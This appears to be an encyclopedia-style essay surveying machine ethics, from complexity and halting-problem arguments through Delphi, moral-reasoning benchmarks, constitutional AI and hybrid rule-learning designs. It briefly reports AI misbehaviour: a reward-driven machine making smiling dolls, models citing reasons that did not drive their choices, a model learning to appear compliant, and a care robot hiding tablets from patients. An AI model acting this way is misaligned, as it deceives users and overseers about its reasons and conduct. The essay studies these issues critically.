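Stenseke (2023), in *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics*, worked out some of the computing requirements. Scoring a list of single actions takes little computation, because doubling the number of actions only doubles the time. The computation required rises steeply when an agent can combine actions, since the value of a combination may differ from the sum of its parts. For example, either of two drugs might help a patient, but both together might kill her.

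To be sure of finding the best combination of actions, a program has to check all of them. With *n* possible actions, there are 2ⁿ − 1 combinations, so four actions give 15 and 30 give more than a billion. A machine that checked a billion combinations per second would take about 13 days for 50 actions, and each further action would double the time. If the order of the actions also matters, even four actions give 64 possible plans.

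This calculation understates the difficulty, because it assumes that the value of each combination is given. In reality the machine has to predict the consequences, which is also intractable in general, even approximately. From these and similar results for rules and learning, Stenseke concluded that perfect moral machines are impossible.

The conclusion is sound, but perfection is a very high standard. The results describe the worst case, in which any action might interact with any other, and most real choices have more structure. Stenseke pointed out that the results also apply to human brains. Bentham and other classical utilitarians did not expect anyone to calculate every consequence before acting, and used their principle mainly as a standard for judging acts. Stenseke did not take the results as a reason to give up, and in *How to build nice robots* (2025) recommended developing moral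 machines bottom-up, with close attention to the human practices in which they will work.

### The halting problem

Passamonti (2024), in *Why Machines Can't Be Moral*, tried to show that explicit machines that infer their principles bottom-up cannot be moral agents. The argument relies on Alan Turing's 1936 theorem that no single program can determine, for every program and input, whether that program will eventually stop.

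Passamonti imagined a drone on its way to bomb a military base that must decide whether to abort when civilians gather near the target. If its calculation never ends, it will carry on and strike the base without having decided to. Turing's theorem rules out a general program that could always determine in advance whether the drone will reach a decision. Passamonti argued that a moral agent must be able to decide in every situation, and that the drone is therefore not a moral agent.

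The theorem doesn't support this conclusion. It rules out a single method that works for all programs, but engineers can often prove that a particular program stops. Many neural networks perform a fixed number of operations for each input, so they always finish. The drone's designers could also add a timer that aborts the strike if the program hasn't decided within two seconds. The example is dangerous because someone chose to make the drone keep going by default.

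Passamonti also stated without argument that a human operator would always reach a decision. But people sometimes freeze or hesitate until it is too late. If moral agency required a guarantee of deciding in time, humans would not meet the requirement either, and a machine with a timer would come closer to meeting it.

### Experts or the majority?

Somebody has to choose a program's principles, even if the program works perfectly. The Andersons began their answer by rejecting ethical relativism, the view that right and wrong depend on a person's society or own opinion. They argued that a relativist can't criticise a society that approves of slavery, or even say that tolerance is good everywhere. They accepted that customs differ and that experts disagree about issues such as abortion, but said neither fact shows that all moral views are equally correct.

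That is why they wanted machines to act only where ethicists agree, and expected ethicists to settle more of the disputed cases over time. They later added that people are more likely to agree on how machines should treat humans than on how humans should treat each other. This is plausible for a machine that reminds patients to take their medicine, since hardly anyone thinks it should remind a patient about a vitamin pill every five minutes.

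But the argument against relativism doesn't establish that ethicists should choose. Even if there is a right answer about abortion, perhaps nobody has the authority to build it into other people's machines. Disputed cases are also hard to avoid once a machine is in use. If ethicists disagree about whether EthEl should tell the doctor about a patient's refusal, not telling the doctor is one of the disputed options.

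In *What Statistics Could Do for Ethics?*, presented at the symposium, Rzepka and Araki (2005) worried that rules written by ethicists might not be universal, and thought household robots would be safer "imitating millions, not a few". As an alternative, they proposed a system that would search the web for people's opinions, usual behaviour and its consequences, and use word counts to estimate how good or bad an action seemed to most people. In later work, they had a program act only when more than two thirds of people agreed.

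Under both proposals, the machine acts when there is agreement and holds back when there isn't, but they differ over whose agreement counts. The Andersons wondered whether users would accept average morality from a machine or demand something better. A majority can also be wrong about slavery, which was the Andersons' reason for rejecting relativism.

A much larger survey shows which preferences a program would contain if it were based on public opinion. Edmond Awad and colleagues (2018), in *The Moral Machine experiment*, collected nearly 40 million decisions from people in 233 countries and territories. Players of an online game saw a driverless car whose brakes had failed and chose whom it should kill. Around the world, they tended to save humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old.

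The strength of these preferences varied by culture. In a group of countries that included Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, the preference for the young was much weaker than elsewhere. Designers of a robot that imitates the majority would therefore have to choose which majority, and a car might have to change its priorities when it crosses a border. The players were also volunteers, many of them young men, so they weren't a representative sample of humanity despite giving 40 million answers.

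Experts and the public can disagree. In 2017, a German government ethics commission ruled out choosing between potential crash victims by age, but the players strongly favoured the young. The Andersons' method would presumably follow the commission, and Rzepka and Araki's would follow the players.

The philosopher John Harris objected in *The Immoral Machine* (2020) that finding out what the public prefers does not give anyone moral permission to program cars to kill accordingly. He is right, but Awad and colleagues had not claimed that it does. They wrote that public preferences should not necessarily decide policy, though people may refuse to buy or tolerate cars whose rules they find repugnant. Harris's objection is more damaging to Rzepka and Araki, whose robot would act on agreement alone. Expert agreement does not give moral permission either, so the Andersons also need a further argument.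 The same dispute arose again over Delphi, a model trained on crowd workers' moral judgments, and over the constitutions that AI companies write for their chatbots.

### Would the theory permit the machine?

In 2009, the philosopher Ryan Tonkens challenged machine ethicists to find an ethical framework that they could implement in machines and that also permitted them to create such machines. If the framework forbade this, he argued, they would be acting against the ethics they were programming.

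Tonkens concluded that Kant's ethics fails as a basis for moral machines. A Kantian moral agent is rational and free, and a free agent can sometimes act immorally. Machine ethicists want a machine that reliably follows its rules, which would not be free in Kant's sense. Even if they built a free one, they would be making it to serve human purposes, and Kant forbids treating a rational being merely as a means.

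White, in *Autonomous Reboot*, restated Tonkens's challenge as a dilemma in which machine ethicists fail whether or not they build a truly moral machine. He then argued that people ought to build fully autonomous machines and grant them rights. In this version, the dispute is mainly about whether machines could have Kantian autonomy. Tonkens himself asked the broader question of whether each candidate theory is consistent with the project, using Kant's only as an example.

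The Andersons can avoid the Kantian problem by building a machine that follows rules taken from Kant but is not a free agent, so that nobody uses a rational being as a tool. They would have to stop calling the machine a Kantian agent, but this matters little because they never wanted a morally responsible machine. Utilitarianism passes Tonkens's test more easily, since it permits building any machine that does enough good, but Grau thought robots should never apply it to humans. A list of prima facie duties seems to pass too, provided the machine is not a being that can be wronged.

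## Do explicit principles still work when machines learn?

Bill Hibbard criticised the symposium's reliance on logic in his *Rebuttal to Reviews for 2005 AAAI Symposium on Machine Ethics*, drawing on a theory of how minds learn. He thought that intelligence depends on reinforcement learning, in which an animal or machine learns to repeat behaviour that earns a reward. To work out which actions earned the reward, the learner builds a model of causes and effects. Logic develops as part of that model, so the model may override ethical rules that programmers have stated directly in logic.

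Suppose a care robot has a rule against deceiving patients, and learns that patients take more of their tablets if it hides them in yoghurt. The rule stops the robot only if its learned model classifies hiding the tablets as deception.

Hibbard had a stake in the debate, because the symposium had rejected his own paper and offered him a poster instead. The paper, *The Ethics and Politics of Super-Intelligent Machines* (2005), proposed putting ethics into the reward, so that intelligent machines would learn whatever behaviour increased people's long-term satisfaction with their lives, with priority for the least happy. Critics said that such a machine might fill the world with smiling dolls. Hibbard replied that a superintelligent machine would recognise human happiness better than humans do. But a machine could know that dolls aren't happy and still make them if its reward depended on smiles.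 Like a rulebook, Hibbard's reward also needed special clauses. He suggested counting dead people as maximally unhappy, so that machines would not kill people whom nobody could console.

Marcello Guarini, the one author whom Hibbard exempted from his complaint, had tried learning without rules and concluded that machines would need principles. Wallach (2007), in *Artificial Moral Agents (AMAs)*, described how Guarini trained a neural network on 22 short cases. For example, he labelled Jack killing Jill permissible in a case where innocent lives are saved and impermissible in one where Jack makes a lot of money. The network then classified 38 further cases fairly well, though it could pick up a bias against men or women if the training cases didn't show Jack and Jill doing the same things.

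The network could not give reasons for its verdicts. Guarini thought a more complete moral agent would have to, because principles help people revise their judgments. Someone who condemns Jack and excuses Jill for the same act must either find a relevant difference between the cases or change one of the verdicts, and stating the difference means stating at least part of a principle. In a later article, *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition*, he also questioned the philosopher Jonathan Dancy's suggestion that neural networks could help explain how people judge cases without relying on principles. Guarini's point about revision is a good argument that principles are needed to correct judgments, but it doesn't show that principles have to produce the judgments or be inside the machine.

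Hibbard's complaint was also too crude. Rzepka and Araki had counted words on the web, and the Andersons wanted their system to use cases to learn which duty takes priority. These programs could learn, but most needed a person to describe each case in a form they could use, and nobody could do that for every situation in a hospital. MedEthEx needed a score for every duty, and Guarini's cases contained little besides the morally relevant facts.

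### Delphi

In 2021, Liwei Jiang and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI released Delphi, which accepted ordinary sentences. It was a prominent early test, though not the first, of whether a machine could learn moral judgment from people's answers. Delphi returned "It's wrong" for killing a bear but rated killing a bear to save your child as acceptable. It rated exploding a nuclear bomb to save your child as unacceptable.

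Jiang and colleagues trained Delphi on 1.7 million examples of people's judgments. They reported that human evaluators accepted up to 92.1% of Delphi's answers, compared with 52.3% of answers from GPT-3, a general language model of the time, when GPT-3 was given no examples. A journal published a later version of the study in 2025.

Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022), in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, argued that such a model would be unsafe no matter how accurate it was. They traced its training data to five earlier datasets, three of which came largely or entirely from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. Paid crowd workers supplied the judgments, and where the datasets recorded who these workers were, most were white and American. At best, the model could reproduce what these workers thought at the time.

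Some of Delphi's judgments weren't about morality. Its answer to drinking soy milk with a soy allergy was "It's bad", which is sensible health advice. Its answer was "you shouldn't" for both drinking coffee while pregnant and drinking coffee as a Mormon, although the first is a medical matter and the second a religious one.

Jiang and colleagues called Delphi a model of descriptive ethics, meaning it reports what people believe. Talat and colleagues replied that a machine gives a moral verdict when it labels an act wrong, whatever its makers call it. They are right about the wording, which the makers could have changed to "most of our crowd workers thought this was wrong". Their deeper objection is that people develop their ethics by arguing and by rejecting accepted norms, and an average of existing opinions can't replace that process. This objection is serious for a program that returns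 a verdict of a few words and less so for a chatbot that can set out the opposing arguments, though a chatbot may still favour one side.

### Finding the facts that matter

People who ask for moral advice rarely know in advance which details are relevant. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models could identify those details. They gave six models 12 short moral cases from published research and asked them to identify the relevant facts, explain how important each was and why, give an overall judgment and note any missing information. Members of the public answered the same questions, and the researchers kept the best human answer to each case. A separate group of 590 non-experts then compared pairs of answers.

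In a second experiment, the researchers used 12 unpublished cases, removed morally loaded words and surrounded the relevant facts with irrelevant detail. They also added answers from professional philosophers and recruited 586 new judges.

The study reports its results as differences in log-odds, β. The chance that a judge prefers the model's answer to the lay answer is 1 / (1 + e^(−β)), so a β of 0 means an even chance. Converting the results for finding the relevant facts gives these percentages:

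| Model | Published cases | New cases |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | no significant difference |
| o1 | 56% | no significant difference |
| DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53% | 41% |
| Llama 3.3 | no significant difference | no significant difference |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | no significant difference | 45% |

Four models did better than the lay answers on the published cases. None did better on the new cases, and three did worse. The models may have seen the published cases in training, and those cases had already been stripped of most irrelevant detail. Kilov and colleagues concluded that standard tests overestimate models' moral competence.

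The reversal is real but modest. Even Claude 3.7 Sonnet would win about two comparisons in five against the best of several human answers. On the new cases, no model was significantly worse than the lay answers at giving reasons or reaching a conclusion. The philosophers didn't significantly outperform the public on anything, so either their training didn't help with these cases or the judges couldn't recognise that it had. All six models date from 2024 or early 2025, so their scores are weak evidence about the much stronger models of late 2026. The distinction between finding the facts and reasoning about them is still useful, because a machine that overlooks a patient's panic will apply even a perfect principle to an incomplete description of the case.

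### Do the stated reasons match the choices?

The Andersons wanted a machine to justify its acts by citing principles it actually follows. Language models readily generate text that cites principles, but their behavior might depend on something else.

Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, gave 13 language models six classic dilemmas, including the trolley problem and the case of Heinz, who must decide whether to steal a drug for his dying wife. They posed the dilemmas in three ways: directly, with an instruction to reason step by step, and with an instruction to answer as a moral philosopher. Other models sorted more than 600 responses into the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral development, which run from avoiding punishment to following universal principles.

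About 86% of the responses fell into the top two stages, compared with roughly 20% for human adults. The researchers suspected that training had taught the models to sound morally mature. To test this, they compared the stage of each model's reasoning with the stage its choice seemed to fit. The two were strongly associated overall, at 0.61 on a scale from 0 to 1 (Cramér's V), but some models repeatedly gave high-stage reasons for lower-stage choices. The gaps were largest in GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-80B, and smallest in DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3-235B, two large models trained for reasoning.

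Kohlberg's stages are a poor tool for this comparison because they classify people's reasons, not their choices. Someone can refuse to steal the drug out of fear of prison or out of respect for a universal right to property, so it is hard to identify a "lower-stage choice", and some of the mismatches may come from the scoring. We may also learn little from the models' high-stage scores. Kasat and colleagues acknowledged that the top of Kohlberg's scale resembles what developers train models to say, and that their results can't establish what happens inside a model.

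Even a perfect match between a model's stated reasons and its choices would not have satisfied the Andersons, because the model could choose an answer first and then write a principle to fit it. Kasat and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which models' written reasoning left out what had influenced their answers, which is more direct evidence against trusting a model's justification. A better test would change the consideration a model cites and see whether its choice changes too.

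### What counts as a good answer?

In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026), Menghang Zhu and Seth Lazar argued that researchers had become too pessimistic. Lazar had also worked on *Discerning What Matters*. He and Zhu re-examined MoReBench, a test for which philosophers had listed the points that a good analysis of each dilemma should cover. Models' ordinary answers had covered only around 60–75% of them.

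Zhu and Lazar asked the models to write such lists themselves. Lists by Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 covered 84–89% of the philosophers' points on a sample of 100 dilemmas, while the same models' ordinary answers covered only 68–72%. This suggests the models could identify many considerations that their ordinary answers left out. Such omissions are often reasonable, since good advice doesn't mention everything.

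The pair also found that 44% of the philosophers' criteria were too specific by the benchmark's own standard. After they had those criteria rewritten, the average score of 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3.

These results show that the original scores were a poor measure of moral reasoning, but they don't show that the reasoning was good. Mistral 7B, a small model from 2023, covered 86% of the philosophers' points with its list, more than Gemini 2.5 Pro did. This suggests that the test probably measures knowledge of common moral considerations more than the ability to weigh them. Making criteria more general also tends to raise scores, and GPT-5.4, one of the models tested, proposed the changes to the criteria. Zhu and Lazar limited their claim to structured dilemmas, so it doesn't contradict the finding that some earlier models missed relevant facts among distracting ones.

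Both optimists and pessimists need a standard for a good answer. LaCroix and Luccioni, in *Metaethical perspectives on 'benchmarking' AI ethics* (2025), argued that no benchmark can measure whether a machine is ethical. A benchmark compares a machine's answers with correct ones, so an ethics benchmark assumes that moral facts exist and that its makers know them. Many philosophers deny the first assumption. Surveys can't supply the correct answers, because they only show what people think. Dilemmas make especially bad test questions, since philosophers design them to have no agreed solution. Even if moral facts exist, a test can't cover all the rare situations in which a machine might do serious harm.

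The argument applies directly to Delphi's 92.1%, which measures agreement with people, and to MoReBench, whose standard is what some philosophers thought worth mentioning. It is weaker against tests of whether a model's reasons match its choices, because those compare the model with itself. LaCroix and Luccioni go too far if they mean that testing is pointless. A hospital can test whether a program respects its consent policy without settling whether moral facts exist. They would call this measuring values, and would want the hospital to state whose values they are. That requirement is sensible and would have improved the reports on Delphi.

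### Principles as training material

Written principles returned to AI in 2022, when Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, described a method called constitutional AI. They wrote a list of principles in ordinary English. A language model answered requests, criticised its answers against a principle and rewrote them, and the researchers trained it on the rewritten answers. In a second stage, a model chose which of two answers better fitted a principle, and these choices determined the rewards for reinforcement learning. The method built ethics into the reward, as Hibbard wanted, while keeping the principles in language people can read, as the Andersons wanted.

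The much longer constitution that Anthropic published in January 2026 describes the character and values the company wants Claude to have and explains why. Anthropic generally prefers good judgment to fixed procedures, but the constitution includes a short list of absolute prohibitions, such as helping to create weapons that could cause mass casualties.

MedEthEx compared every case with its principle, so editing the principle would have changed its advice at once. Training on a constitution instead adjusts the billions of numbers that determine a model's output. The trained model can answer a question without consulting the constitution, and nothing guarantees that the answer follows from it. If Anthropic deleted a paragraph from the published document, a model it had already trained would behave as before.

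A model trained this way doesn't fit neatly into Moor's classification. It can discuss the principles and apply them to a new case, which an implicit ethical agent such as a cash machine can't do. But people who have read the constitution still have to test the model to find out how far the training achieved what Anthropic intended.

Anthropic also chose the principles. The philosopher Amanda Askell led the writing, with contributions from colleagues and comments from outside experts and Claude models. The Andersons looked to ethicists for principles, and Rzepka and Araki looked to the public, but Anthropic decided for everyone who uses its product. Publishing the text lets outsiders criticise the choice but doesn't let them take part in making it.

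### Combining principles with learning

Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021), in *Taking Principles Seriously*, proposed to let machines learn facts but not ethics. They argued that observing what people do or approve of can't by itself establish what anyone ought to do. Their warning was Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from Twitter users and was soon repeating their racist and misogynistic remarks. In their hybrid system, a principle determines which facts matter, and learning from data establishes whether those facts hold. They illustrated this with an ambulance:

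1. The designer states a plan and the reason for it, such as using the siren whenever it would get the ambulance there sooner.
2. A principle derived from Kant requires that the reason would still hold if everyone to whom it applied did the same.
3. This produces a factual question: would sirens still save time if all ambulances used them on every trip, emergency or not?
4. The system answers the question from data about drivers. If most drivers would start ignoring sirens, the plan is unethical.

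The method shows whether a mistake lies in the principle or in the facts. But the result depends on how the designer states the reason. A thief's plan could pass if it were described so narrowly that nobody else would ever be in the same position. Kim and colleagues try to prevent this by requiring the most general reasons that the agent takes to justify the act. Programmers can write those reasons into a rule-based system, and the proposal requires rules for the part that makes ethical decisions. With a language model, someone would first have to find out what its real reasons were.

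Brophy (2025), in *Black Box Deployed*, objected to putting a rule-based system in charge of a language model, because the model might learn to appear compliant and a simple set of rules could hardly supervise something far more capable. Brophy proposed judging such models by ten criteria that mostly concern their behaviour. For example, a model should make decisions that reasonable people could defend, respond to context, resist manipulation, accept correction and acknowledge real moral disagreement. Brophy illustrated the criteria with an imaginary self-driving bus, and admitted that many of them are hard to measure.

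One criterion, partial transparency, allows what Brophy calls "sound confabulation", an explanation that justifies a decision well even if it didn't cause the decision. People often explain their own moral judgments this way. Such an explanation may be good enough for advice, because a user can assess the argument on its merits, but it isn't good enough for a machine that acts. If a principle played no part in one decision, there is no assurance that the next decision will follow it.

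Brophy's objection to rules is strongest against rules that rely on the model's own account of what it is doing, and weaker against limits on actions. For example, a hospital can block any order above the maximum dose, however persuasive the model's argument for it. Testers also need written principles to apply the behavioural criteria, because they have to know what they are looking for.

The two proposals could work together in a system like EthEl, the Andersons' medication reminder. A language model could estimate from a patient's messages whether a refusal comes from panic or from a settled decision, while a written principle determines when to notify the doctor. Testers could measure how often the model misreads a refusal, and the hospital could change the principle without retraining the model.
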